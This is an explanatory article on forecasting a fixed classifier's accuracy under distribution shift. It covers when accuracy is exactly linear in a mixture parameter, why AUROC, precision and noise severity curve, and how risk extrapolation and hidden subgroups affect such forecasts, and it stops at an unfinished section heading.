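# Stress tests along a shift parameter: forecasting a classifier's robustness in deployment, and the limits of linear extrapolation

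## What is a stress test along a shift parameter?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input one of a fixed set of labels, such as "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia" for an X-ray, or one of a thousand kinds of object for a photograph. Engineers train it by adjusting its internal numbers (its weights) until its outputs mostly agree with the labels on a large set of examples. In a stress test along a shift parameter, the tester keeps the trained weights fixed and measures performance on a series of test sets that differ in a single adjustable quantity, the shift parameter. If accuracy falls by the same amount at each step of the series, the tester can extend the line to forecast accuracy under untested conditions.

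A trained classifier whose weights stay the same while the test data change is a fixed predictor, written f. Its inputs X and correct labels Y come from some probability distribution P. A loss function ℓ scores each prediction, and the risk of the predictor is its expected loss on P:

$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P}\,[\ell(f(X),Y)]$$

With 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, the risk is the error rate, and accuracy is one minus the risk. The risk has the subscript P because a predictor's risk and accuracy depend on the distribution. The training distribution is the source of the training examples, and the deployment distribution is the source of the cases the classifier meets in use. Data from the training distribution are called in-distribution (ID), and data from a different one are called out-of-distribution (OOD). *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution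 Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a recommender system that learns from users in the United States and then has to serve users in other countries, whose tastes differ.

### Why a held-out test set is not enough

People usually test a classifier by setting aside a random part of the data before training and measuring accuracy on it afterwards. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) describe the result as a contract that covers only average performance on future data from the training distribution.

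How far accuracy falls on shifted data varies widely between tasks. In *Wild-Time*, Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier to predict students' gender from American yearbook portraits taken before 1970. It scored 98.0% on held-out portraits from the same years and 79.5% on later ones. A classifier that identified land use from satellite images scored 58.1% on held-out images from its training years and 54.1% on later ones. The yearbook classifier had a much higher held-out score but a much larger drop, which an engineer could not have foreseen from the held-out scores. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) reports that medical image classifiers with good validation scores still often fail on new scanners or different groups of patients.

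*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes shifts caused by changes in the population, such as customers using a service less than they did, from shifts caused by faults in the software that prepares the data, such as a failed table join that records active customers as inactive. Engineers can't always measure the effect on a classifier's performance directly, because the correct labels come late or never. For example, a lender learns of a default months after granting the loan.

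The other cause lies in the training data. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) cites an image classifier that failed on cows at the beach because it had learned to rely on the background, such as a grassy field. If nearly every cow in the training set stands on grass, a classifier that detects cows and one that detects grass get nearly the same held-out score. Such an association between the label and an irrelevant attribute is called a spurious correlation. Machine-learning researchers call it underspecification when a training procedure can return either kind of classifier with equal ID performance. Changing the random seed, which fixes the initial weights and the order of the data, can then change which kind it returns.

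### Three kinds of stress test

A stress test is an evaluation built to probe behaviour that a held-out test set does not reveal. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish three kinds.

A stratified evaluation splits an ordinary test set by a feature, such as skin type, and compares performance between the parts. It needs no new data, only a record of the feature, and it reveals poor performance in a small group that a good average would hide.

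In a shifted evaluation, the tester measures average performance on a distribution P′ that differs from the original test distribution P in a specified way. The tester can get P′ by transforming the inputs, for example by adding noise to photographs, or by collecting new data with a different instrument or search procedure.

A contrastive evaluation changes one aspect of a single input and checks whether the output changes when it should not. In an example from *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021), a program rates the sentiment of reviews, and swapping "Mexican" for "Indian" in a phrase about tasty food should not change the rating. The test measures how often outputs change, which is not the same as accuracy on any deployment distribution. The paper shows that what such a test implies for accuracy under shift depends on the causal structure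 of the data, in particular on whether the text causes the label or the label causes the text.

A sweep is a graded series of shifted evaluations of one fixed predictor. It uses a whole family of test distributions P_θ, where the shift parameter θ says how far each has moved from the training distribution. Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022), in *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets*, define such a family formally and place the training distribution at zero. The sweep then traces accuracy as a function of θ:

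$$a_f(\theta) = 1 - R_{P_\theta}(f)$$

A single shifted test can show a drop in performance, but not how that drop changes with the strength of the shift. In *CNS-Bench*, Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) argue that shifts such as snow vary by degree, from a few flakes to an object buried in white. They tested more than 40 image classifiers on 14 weather and style shifts at graded strengths, and the ranking of the classifiers changed with the strength. A buyer who looked at only one strength could therefore pick the wrong classifier for another. Forecasting also requires at least three points to check whether the relation is linear, because a straight line fits any two.

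### Common shift parameters

Perhaps the simplest parameter is the proportion of each class. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, imagine a pneumonia classifier trained in August on data in which 0.1% of patients have the disease. In January, the same classifier flags 5% of patients. Pneumonia looks the same on an X-ray as it did in August, but more patients have it. This is label shift, in which the distribution of labels, p(y), changes while the distribution of inputs given the label, p(x|y), stays fixed. The shift parameter is the true share of patients with pneumonia, which may well be above the 5% that the classifier flags. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) lists seasons, public health measures, demographic change and new clinical practice among the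 causes of changes in prevalence.

A second parameter is the strength of a spurious correlation, μ, which is the share of test cases in which an irrelevant attribute matches the label as it mostly did in training. Veitch and colleagues varied μ in a test on Amazon clothing reviews. They took BERT, a language model already trained on general text, and trained it further to predict whether readers had found a review helpful. In the training data, positive sentiment and helpfulness agreed in only 30% of cases, so a negative tone was a fair sign of a helpful review, and μ was 0.7. The ordinarily trained classifier's accuracy fell steeply as agreement rose in the test data, and by 80% agreement (μ = 0.2) it did worse than random guessing. Classifiers trained with a suitable penalty on the use of sentiment lost less accuracy as μ changed, but they were somewhat less accurate at the training value.

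The way the experimenters varied the agreement in that experiment complicates fitting a line. They moved the number of votes at which a review counts as helpful, so the same review can have different labels at different points of the sweep. In a companion task, predicting the product category, they varied the agreement by choosing which reviews to include and left every label unchanged. Only this second sweep combines the same kinds of case in different proportions.

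Corruption severity is the best-known parameter for images. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) applied 15 types of corruption, including noise, blur, fog and compression, to the validation photographs of ImageNet, a large object-recognition dataset. Each type has five levels of severity. The benchmark, ImageNet-C, is for testing networks, not training them. Its severity scale is a human choice, and equal steps along it need not reduce accuracy by equal amounts. For CLIP, a model trained on images with their captions, *SwordBench* (2026) reports visible harm from Gaussian noise only from level 3 up, and from shot noise only from level 4 up. It leaves out level 5, where the object is often no longer recognisable. Stammel and colleagues call the choice of severity inherently difficult for much the same reason,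 because a weak corruption changes little and a strong one may produce images that would never occur in a clinic.

Time elapsed since training is a shift parameter that requires no artificial changes to the data. Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, trained classifiers on yearbook portraits up to a cutoff year and tested them on every other period. Convolutional networks, which combine features from small patches of the image, fell from near 90% accuracy towards chance as the gap in years grew. That smooth decline is an average over many cutoff years, and the longest gaps can come only from the earliest cutoffs, which had the least training data. Strictly, a sweep follows one classifier, and its results can be less smooth. With a single cutoff at 1970, Yao and colleagues found higher accuracy on portraits from 1991–1996 than on those from 1981–1986. Elapsed years are a proxy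 for changes in hair and clothing, and fashions do not become steadily less like those of the training period.

The last parameter is the size of a change in one causal mechanism, with everything else held fixed. The example of Thams and colleagues is a classifier that predicts disease from a patient's age, from whether a doctor ordered a laboratory test, and from the test result if there is one. The bare fact of the order is informative, because doctors tend to test people they suspect of being ill. Now suppose testing policy changes. If A is age, Y disease and O the order, the shifted mechanism is

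$$P_\delta(O=1 \mid A,Y) = \sigma(\eta(A,Y) + \delta)$$

where η is the log-odds of a test in the training data and σ is the function that turns log-odds back into a probability. At δ = 0 nothing has changed. At δ = 1 the odds of a test are about 2.7 times what they were, so a patient who had a 20% chance of being tested now has about a 40% chance. Ages and the rate of disease stay as they were. The attraction of such a parameter is that a hospital can say what a given value would mean in practice, and rule some values out. With separate values of δ for sick and healthy patients and no limit on either, the worst case is a hospital that tests all the healthy patients and none of the sick.

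### Interpolation and extrapolation

A forecast for a value of θ between tested values is interpolation, and one beyond the last tested value is extrapolation. People usually want to extrapolate, because labelled data tend to be scarcest for the conditions furthest from training.

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* defines extrapolation more strictly, as leaving the set of all mixtures of the distributions one already has. Suppose a tester has measured accuracy at μ = 0.9 and μ = 0.8, on test sets that differ only in the proportions of their cases. Any mixture of the two sets has a μ between those values, and because risk is linear in the distribution, its risk is the average of the two measured risks, weighted in the same proportions. Extending the line beyond these mixtures is well justified for any possible population, including one at μ = 0, where the cue always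 misleads. The line has no meaning at μ = −0.1, because no population contains a negative share of cases.

We have no such assurance with corruption severity. Someone who had tested CLIP on shot noise at levels 1 to 3 would have seen little harm, extrapolated a nearly flat line and failed to predict the drop at level 4.

### Two linear relations

Two different straight lines appear in research on robustness, and evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for the other. A table of accuracies with a row for each classifier and a column for each test distribution shows the difference. The numbers here are invented.

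| Classifier | θ = 0 (training) | θ = 1 | θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| D | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| E | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| F | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.60 |

Each row shows how one classifier performs across many distributions as the shift changes. In rows A, B and C, accuracy changes linearly with θ, so any two measurements of one of these classifiers determine the third. But all three have the same ID accuracy, so it doesn't help predict which will score 0.80 at θ = 2 and which will score 0.60.

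Plotting OOD against ID performance compares many classifiers across two columns of the table, one for each distribution. D, E and F lie exactly on a line in this plot, because each is 0.20 less accurate at θ = 2 than at θ = 0. But along each of their rows, accuracy does not change linearly with θ. Extending the first step of row D in a straight line would forecast an accuracy of 0.86 at θ = 2, while the true figure is 0.70.

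For many real pairs of distributions, the points for different classifiers lie close to one line, a finding known as accuracy on the line, but there are exceptions. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 predictors of eye pressure from genetic data that differed only in which of several nearly interchangeable gene variants they used. Performance on held-out British patients was only weakly related to performance on non-British patients, with a rank correlation of 0.135, where 1 would mean the same order in both groups and 0 no relation. This result does not show whether any single predictor's performance would decline in a straight line as the share of non-British patients rose.

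Forecasting from a sweep requires labelled results for the predictor at several values of θ, an estimate of where deployment lies on the same scale, and a reason to think the line stays straight that far. Forecasting from accuracy on the line requires the predictor's own ID accuracy and the ID and OOD accuracies of other classifiers that it can be expected to resemble. Those OOD accuracies must be measured on labelled data from deployment or something close to it.

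## When is a fixed classifier's accuracy exactly linear in the shift?

Accuracy is exactly linear in the shift when every test distribution in the sweep mixes the same two component distributions and only the proportions change. Such a series is a mixture family. To draw a case from it, the tester draws from the first component with probability 1 − θ and from the second with probability θ:

$$P_\theta = (1-\theta)P_0 + \theta P_1$$

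For a fixed predictor, the loss on a given case is the same number at every θ, and only the weight of that case in the expected loss changes. Therefore

$$R_{P_\theta}(f)=\sum_{x,y}\ell(f(x),y)\,\big[(1-\theta)P_0(x,y)+\theta P_1(x,y)\big]=(1-\theta)R_0+\theta R_1$$

where R₀ and R₁ are the risks on the two components. (For continuous inputs, an integral replaces the sum.) The slope is R₁ − R₀, and measurements at any two values of θ determine the line. The derivation assumes nothing about the kind of classifier, so a deep network with millions of weights has as straight a line as a one-line rule. It does assume that the weights stay fixed. If engineers retrain the classifier for each test distribution, R₀ and R₁ themselves change with θ.

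With more than two components, the risk is the sum of the component risks weighted by their shares, so a sweep is linear if every share changes linearly with θ. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) shows that the change in risk depends on how far the shares move, how much the group risks differ, and whether the shares move towards the groups with higher risk. If all groups have the same risk, changing the shares doesn't change the overall risk. Plotting accuracy against the odds θ/(1 − θ) instead of θ turns a sloped line into a curve.

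### Class proportions

The simplest mixing proportion is the share of positive cases, such as patients with pneumonia. Let π be that share. The classifier's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of positives that it flags, and its true negative rate (TNR) is the share of negatives that it clears. Its accuracy is

$$a(\pi) = \pi\,\mathrm{TPR} + (1-\pi)\,\mathrm{TNR} = \mathrm{TNR} + \pi\,(\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{TNR})$$

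Under label shift, TPR and TNR don't depend on the prevalence π, so accuracy is linear in π with slope TPR − TNR. For example, a pneumonia classifier that flags 80% of patients with the disease and clears 96% of those without it has a slope of −0.16. Its accuracy falls from 0.960 when 0.1% of patients have pneumonia to 0.944 when 10% do. A useless classifier that clears everybody has a slope of −1, and its accuracy falls from 0.999 to 0.90 over the same range. The two classifiers are equally accurate when about 4.8% of patients have the disease.

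*Elaboration on Two Points Raised* (Holte, 2006) describes cost curves, a method for comparing classifiers that Holte developed with Chris Drummond. One axis combines the class ratio with the relative cost of the two kinds of error, and the other shows expected cost. Each classifier is a straight line on this plot. On data about Japanese credit applications, the line for a full decision tree crossed the line for a tree with a single test at about 0.45 on the combined axis. The full tree's expected cost was lower than the simple tree's below that point and higher above it.

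Many classifiers output a score, and the user flags every case above a chosen threshold. Each threshold has its own line, as *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) explains. If the user picks the best threshold for each class ratio, the loss at each ratio is the lowest value on any of these lines, and the resulting curve bends. Two measurements therefore determine the rest only if the threshold stays fixed along with the weights.

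### Correlation strength

For a spurious correlation, the tester has to keep track of two attributes of each case: the label Y and the irrelevant cue V, each 0 or 1. Together they define four subgroups. Makar and D'Amour (2022), in *Fairness and Robustness in Anti-Causal Prediction*, use the example of a network that detects pneumonia (Y) in chest X-rays, where the cue is the patient's sex (V). They consider all test distributions that keep the overall share of pneumonia fixed and change only how common each sex is among the sick and among the healthy. Let R_vy be the risk in the subgroup with V = v and Y = y, π again the share of positives, and q_y the share of cases with V = 1 among those with label y. The overall risk on such a distribution is the average of the four subgroup risks, weighted by the sizes of the subgroups:

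$$R = \pi\,\big[q_1 R_{11} + (1-q_1) R_{01}\big] + (1-\pi)\,\big[q_0 R_{10} + (1-q_0) R_{00}\big]$$

In a sweep over the correlation strength μ, the tester uses the same share of matching cases in both classes, so q₁ = μ and q₀ = 1 − μ. Substitution gives

$$R(\mu) = \mu\,\underbrace{[\pi R_{11} + (1-\pi)R_{00}]}_{\text{cue and label match}} + (1-\mu)\,\underbrace{[\pi R_{01} + (1-\pi)R_{10}]}_{\text{cue and label conflict}}$$

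This is the mixture formula again, with matching and conflicting cases as the two components. If π changed along the sweep, the two bracketed terms would change with it, and accuracy could stop being linear in the shift.

Take a classifier that is right on 95% of matching cases and 55% of conflicting ones. Its accuracy is

$$a(\mu) = 0.95\mu + 0.55(1-\mu) = 0.55 + 0.40\mu$$

which is 0.91 at μ = 0.9, 0.75 at μ = 0.5 and 0.59 at μ = 0.1. A tester who had measured only the first two values would see a drop of 0.16 over a distance of 0.4, subtract another 0.16 and forecast the third exactly.

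A tester who has recorded the cue in an ordinary held-out set does not need to run the sweep. Among 1,000 cases at μ = 0.9, about 900 match and 100 conflict. Accuracy on the matching cases gives the line's value at μ = 1, and accuracy on the conflicting cases gives its value at μ = 0, so the two together determine the accuracy at every μ. The forecast for μ = 0.1 depends mostly on the 100 conflicting cases, so its sampling error is much larger than that of the held-out accuracy.

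### The slope as a measure of reliance on the cue

The slope of 0.40 is the accuracy on matching cases minus the accuracy on conflicting ones. A classifier that used only the cue would be right on every matching case and wrong on every conflicting one, so its accuracy would equal μ and its slope would be 1. A classifier that ignored the cue would have a slope of 0, provided that matching and conflicting cases were otherwise equally hard.

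A slope between 0 and 1 can be read as the share of cases in which the classifier follows the cue. Suppose it follows the cue in a share r of cases and judges the others on real evidence, with accuracy c. It is then right on r + (1 − r)c of the matching cases and (1 − r)c of the conflicting ones, so the slope is r. The worked example fits r = 0.40 and c ≈ 0.92. But a network that weighed cue and evidence together in every case could produce the same two accuracies, so the slope measures the cue's effect on accuracy without identifying the mechanism.

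Accuracy can also change with μ when the classifier uses no shortcut. Suppose a pneumonia classifier's error rate is 5 percentage points higher for women than for men, among both the sick and the healthy, because women's images are harder to read. Suppose also that the cue counts as matching for sick women and healthy men, and that 30% of patients are sick. Raising μ then replaces more women with men than the reverse, so accuracy rises with a slope of (1 − 2 × 0.3) × 0.05 = 0.02. If equal numbers of patients were sick and healthy, the slope would be zero.

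Makar and D'Amour call a predictor risk invariant if its risk is the same on every distribution in their family. This is a stronger condition than zero slope in μ. A sweep in μ changes the share of women among the sick and the share among the healthy together, so a change in risk in one class can offset a change in the other. Their family lets the two shares vary separately, so risk invariance requires both R₀₀ = R₁₀ and R₀₁ = R₁₁. One way to guarantee these equalities is to satisfy separation, a fairness criterion that requires the classifier's outputs to have the same distribution for both sexes among the sick, and likewise among the healthy.

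Risk invariance usually lowers accuracy somewhat on the training distribution, where the cue is informative. A classifier with a constant accuracy of 0.85 would do worse than the one in the example at μ = 0.9, equally well at μ = 0.75, and better at every μ below that. Constant accuracy doesn't by itself show that a classifier is good. If 30% of patients are sick, a classifier that labels everyone healthy has an accuracy of 0.70 at every μ.

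### A sweep on chest X-rays

Makar and D'Amour ran such a sweep on CheXpert, a public collection of 224,316 chest X-rays from 65,240 patients. They kept images confidently labeled as showing pneumonia and images with no findings. They excluded patients with other lung conditions, some of which look much like pneumonia on an X-ray. They used 70% of the remaining 21,232 X-ray studies for training and validation and 30% for testing.

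They then created a spurious correlation by removing healthy women from the training data until 90% of the pneumonia patients were women and 90% of the healthy patients were men. Overall, 30% of cases had pneumonia, so about 79% of the women in the training data had it, against fewer than 5% of the men. They built six test distributions with μ = 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.95, all with the same share of pneumonia.

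All the classifiers were DenseNet-121 image-recognition networks pretrained on ImageNet. One was fine-tuned on the X-rays in the ordinary way. The other three were fine-tuned with an added penalty on the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between the network's internal representations of men and women. MMD measures how far apart two distributions are.

| Method | What training penalised | AUROC across the sweep |
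|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | nothing related to sex | highest at the training value μ = 0.9, steepest fall as μ moved away |
| M-MMD | any difference between men and women overall | dependence on sex in the opposite direction |
| C-MMD | differences between men and women within each diagnosis | some dependence on sex, less than with ordinary training |
| WM-MMD | differences between men and women after reweighting the data so that sex and pneumonia were unrelated | below ordinary and C-MMD at μ = 0.9, highest on the distributions least like training |

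AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one.

The M-MMD result shows how a penalty can backfire. In the training data, women had pneumonia far more often than men, so a network that represents the two sexes alike overall has to treat women's images as healthier than they are. WM-MMD avoids this by giving rare combinations more weight. With the proportions above, each healthy woman has a weight of 3.4 and each healthy man a weight of 0.73.

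In theory, C-MMD should also have removed the dependence. Makar and D'Amour attribute its failure to small samples. The network trained on batches of 64 images, and the penalty compares men and women within each diagnosis. An average batch would hold about 19 pneumonia patients, only two of them men, so the discrepancy estimated on the training data did not reliably indicate the discrepancy on test data.

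The experimenters also computed the logistic loss, which penalises confident wrong predictions, on all six distributions and measured the gap between its largest and smallest values. The gap was largest with ordinary training, and smaller with WM-MMD than with C-MMD. The gap was smaller for networks whose average output, within each diagnosis, differed less between men and women.

A companion study gives actual AUROC values, but at only two points. In *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, Makar, Packer and colleagues (2022) trained networks on five random splits of the same data and tested them at a skew of 0.9 and with no correlation. A version of the reweighted method scored 0.85 at the skew of 0.9 and 0.75 with no correlation, while ordinary training scored 0.71 and 0.62. The ordinary network was not the best on the training distribution here, though its standard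 errors were above 0.06. Both methods lost about the same amount between the two points, so in this comparison the reweighted method had a higher AUROC at both points but not a flatter line.

The two studies define the skew differently. In the companion study, it is both the share of women who have pneumonia and the share of men who do not. When the skew is 0.5, half of all patients have pneumonia, compared with 30% in training. Accuracy on such a test set would reflect a change in class proportions as well as in the correlation.

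### Metrics that are not linear

Accuracy, logistic loss and the Brier score (the squared difference between a predicted probability and the outcome) are averages over single cases, so the mixture derivation applies to each. AUROC is instead an average over pairs of cases, one positive and one negative. *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics* (2025) notes that overall AUROC can be low even when the classifier ranks cases well within every subgroup, if scores are not comparable between subgroups.

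Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, write AUROC as a weighted sum over pairs of groups. The weight of a pair is the first group's share of the positives times the second group's share of the negatives. Let A_ij be the chance that a random positive with V = i outscores a random negative with V = j. In the chest X-ray sweep, a share μ of the positives has V = 1 and a share μ of the negatives has V = 0. Hence

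$$\mathrm{AUROC}(\mu) = \mu^2 A_{10} + \mu(1-\mu)(A_{11}+A_{00}) + (1-\mu)^2 A_{01}$$

AUROC is quadratic in μ because the sweep remixes the positives and the negatives at the same time. The coefficient of μ² is A₁₀ + A₀₁ − A₁₁ − A₀₀, and the curve is straight only if that coefficient is zero. AUROC would be linear if the tester remixed only one of the two classes, and constant if the tester changed only the class proportions.

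Suppose a network that uses sex as a shortcut has A₁₀ = 0.98, A₁₁ = A₀₀ = 0.85 and A₀₁ = 0.50. Its AUROC is 0.95 at μ = 0.9 and 0.80 at μ = 0.5. A straight line through those points forecasts 0.64 at μ = 0.1, but the true value is 0.57. The tester can avoid this error by measuring a third point and fitting a parabola, or by estimating the four pairwise values from a single test set that records sex.

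The curvature can also be too small to matter, though nothing guarantees this. Kallus and Zhou examined scores that predict reoffending in COMPAS, a dataset of American criminal defendants. The AUROC was 0.737 among Black defendants and 0.701 among white defendants. Across groups, the chance of ranking a white defendant who reoffended above a Black defendant who did not was 0.604, and the chance of ranking a Black defendant who reoffended above a white defendant who did not was 0.813. With these values the coefficient of μ² is only −0.021, so AUROC would change almost linearly between 0.604 and 0.813 as the association between race and reoffending changed.

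Precision, the share of flagged cases that are truly positive, is not linear in class proportions either. Its formula is

$$\mathrm{precision}(\pi) = \frac{\pi\,\mathrm{TPR}}{\pi\,\mathrm{TPR} + (1-\pi)\,\mathrm{FPR}}$$

where FPR, the false positive rate, is 1 − TNR. *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (2020) points out that TPR and FPR do not depend on the class proportions but precision does. For the pneumonia classifier above, with TPR = 0.80 and FPR = 0.04, precision is 0.69 when 10% of patients are sick and 0.83 when 20% are. Extending that line to 40% gives an impossible precision of 1.12, while the true value is 0.93. Both the top and the bottom of the fraction are linear in π, so the tester can forecast each of them and divide afterwards. *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems* (2018) recommends such an adjustment when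 the test set has more positives than real use will. Without it, the reported precision is too optimistic.

### Risk extrapolation as a training objective

The arithmetic that extends a line beyond two measured points can also serve during training. The classifier in the worked example has a risk of 0.09 at μ = 0.9 and 0.13 at μ = 0.8. To get its risk at μ = 0.1, one gives the first distribution a weight of −7 and the second a weight of 8:

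$$8 \times 0.13 - 7 \times 0.09 = 0.41 = 1 - 0.59$$

The weights sum to 1, but one of them is negative. Mathematicians call such a sum an affine combination.

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* proposes training a classifier to do well on the worst affine combination of its training risks, a method called REx. No weight may fall below a limit λ_min, which is negative. The worst combination gives this lowest weight to every training distribution except the one with the highest risk, R_max, so the objective comes to

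$$R_{\max} + |\lambda_{\min}| \sum_{e} (R_{\max} - R_e)$$

where R_e is the risk on training distribution e.

With two training distributions, this objective equals the larger risk plus |λ_min| times the gap between the two risks. In the example, λ_min = −7 gives 0.13 + 7 × 0.04 = 0.41 again. Training on this objective therefore reduces the gap, which flattens the line, even if that raises the risk on the easier distribution. A simpler version, V-REx, minimizes the sum of the training risks plus a constant times their variance.

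The main test used Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in red or green, where the task is to tell 0–4 from 5–9. In the two training sets, 80% and 90% of green digits belonged to the class 5–9, compared with only 10% in the test set. Ordinary training reached 87.4% accuracy on the training sets and 17.1% on the test set. V-REx reached 71.5% and 68.7%, and the best possible accuracy without using colour is 75%. Treating the two training sets together as μ = 0.85 gives slopes of about 0.94 for ordinary training and 0.04 for V-REx. These slopes are rough because the training accuracies come from examples the networks had already seen. Judged by its slope, the ordinary network relied almost entirely on colour.

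REx has done less well elsewhere. On the Colored MNIST task of DomainBed, a benchmark suite for unknown test distributions, V-REx scored 52.1% and ordinary training 52.0%, and the two were also close on three other image datasets. On the chest X-rays, Makar and colleagues measured an AUROC for REx of only 0.60 at the training skew and 0.57 without the correlation. REx is designed to keep this drop small, but the network was not much better than chance in either case. They argue that REx, like M-MMD, enforces equality without correcting for the skewed sampling, which reduces accuracy.

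An affine combination of risks may also not correspond to any real distribution. Suppose a feature is present in 40% of cases in one training set and 60% in another. Weights of −0.5 and 1.5 then describe a possible population, in which 70% of cases have the feature. If the shares are instead 10% and 90%, the same weights give 130% of cases with the feature and −30% without it. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* calls the result a quasiprobability distribution, meaning that its values sum to 1 but some are negative. The formula still gives a value for the risk, but no test set could confirm it.

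Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2021), in *An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization*, doubt that this objective captures what makes extrapolation hard, since it only adds a fixed multiple of the average risk to the worst-case risk. They studied a repeated game in which an opponent picks a new combination each round and the learner then updates the predictor. Finding a predictor that does well over all combinations with negative weights was computationally much harder than finding one for ordinary mixtures. Forecasting for a fixed predictor avoids that difficulty because its two risks are already known.

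### The stable-subgroup assumption

Forecasting deployment performance from a mixture line requires that the classifier perform as well within each subgroup in deployment as it did in the test. This holds if deployment changes the sizes of the subgroups and leaves the inputs inside them alone:

$$P_{\text{deploy}}(X \mid Y, V) = P_{\text{test}}(X \mid Y, V)$$

*ProME* (2026) describes subpopulation shift in the same terms. In the chest X-ray example, the condition means that pneumonia and sex affect an image in the same way at every hospital, and only the association between them varies. Real deployments can violate this condition. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, observe that when overall performance declines in a new setting, it often falls a great deal in some subgroups and little in others. If all subgroups were stable, performance within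 each would stay the same, and only the average would change.

Suppose the conflicting cases in the worked example are of two unrecorded kinds. Half are easy, with accuracy 0.80, and half are hard, with accuracy 0.30, so the average is 0.55. In deployment, 80% of the conflicting cases are hard, so average accuracy across all conflicting cases falls to 0.40. The true line is then 0.40 + 0.55μ, and accuracy at μ = 0.1 is 0.455 instead of the forecast 0.59.

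The sweep would have given no warning, because every test set in it drew its conflicting cases from the same pool, half easy and half hard. Apart from sampling error, all the points therefore lay on the line 0.55 + 0.40μ. When a tester builds a sweep by resampling one pool of data, the accuracies fall on a straight line by construction, so a straight line is not evidence that the subgroups will stay stable.

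Chest X-ray datasets can contain hidden subgroups. A pneumothorax is a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat with a drain, a tube that is visible on the image. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) reports that most pneumothorax images in its data showed a drain and that performance was far worse on those without one. Patients without a drain need the diagnosis most, because nobody has treated them yet. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) cites an AUROC of 0.94 with drains and 0.77 without on one public dataset, and found 0.85 and 0.77 in its own test. If a hospital used such a classifier on new arrivals, the two classes would be the same as in the test set, but the positive class would have a very different mix of cases with and without drains.

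Researchers have argued over how often this happens. Webb and Ting (2005), in *On the Application of ROC Analysis to Predict Classification Performance*, warned against forecasts that hold the true and false positive rates fixed while the class proportions change. They argued that these forecasts are unreliable if a class contains subclasses that affect the inputs and whose frequencies change at different rates. Fawcett and Flach (2005), in *A Response to Webb and Ting's On the Application of ROC Analysis*, replied that the objection applies mainly to one type of problem, and that the forecasts can be expected to hold in some real problems of another type. Holte conceded the following year that cost curves do not cover changes within a class.

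The way testers build a sweep can also break the assumption. When Veitch and colleagues changed the vote threshold in their helpfulness sweep, reviews moved from one subgroup to another, so the subgroup accuracies could change at every step.

The obvious remedy is to record the hidden attribute. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) examined a gap in pneumothorax detection between men and women, who had drains at different rates in the data. The gap was statistically significant in the original data (p < 0.001) but not after the researchers balanced the test data for drains (p > 0.1). In a sweep over sex alone, much of the effect of drains would therefore have looked like an effect of sex, and the slope would have changed wherever doctors used drains differently. Adding drains as a third attribute turns the four subgroups into eight, and the forecast then covers changes in sex, drains or both, as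 long as nothing else changes within each subgroup.

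## What curve results when the shift alters the inputs gradually?

When a shift changes the inputs themselves, accuracy usually follows a curve. Image noise can be increased with or without this kind of change. If a tester adds noise of a fixed strength to a growing share of the test photographs, the test set is a mixture of clean and noisy photographs, and accuracy is exactly linear in the share. If the tester instead adds noise to every photograph and raises the noise's strength, or severity, each photograph becomes a new input at every step, and the classifier may label it correctly at one severity and wrongly at the next. The derivation of the straight line therefore does not apply to severity.

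### A toy model of noise

Suppose a classifier reads a single number from each input. In one class this number has a normal distribution with mean 2 and standard deviation 1, and in the other the mean is −2. The classifier picks the first class when the number is positive. Noise with standard deviation σ widens both distributions without moving their centres, so the standard deviation becomes √(1 + σ²) and the accuracy is

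$$a(\sigma) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{2}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}}\right)$$

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

| σ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.977 | 0.921 | 0.814 | 0.686 |

A line through the first two points predicts 0.754 at σ = 4, which is too high, while a line through the second and third predicts about 0.60, which is too low. The sign of the error therefore depends on where the sweep stops.

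A little noise barely lowers accuracy here because most cases lie far from the boundary at zero. Accuracy falls fastest near σ = 1.3. The decline then slows because accuracy approaches 0.5, the accuracy of random guessing, and never goes below it. The line through the second and third points falls below 0.5 at about σ = 4.9.

With a third measurement, the tester can see the curvature, because the first two drops are 0.056 and 0.107. But a parabola through those three points forecasts 0.45 at σ = 4, which is further from the true value than either line's forecast.

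The two ways of adding noise also give different accuracies at half strength. Adding noise of σ = 2 to half the inputs gives an accuracy of 0.896, midway between 0.977 with no noise and 0.814 with that noise on every input. Adding noise of σ = 1 to all the inputs gives 0.921.

### A shift in the mean

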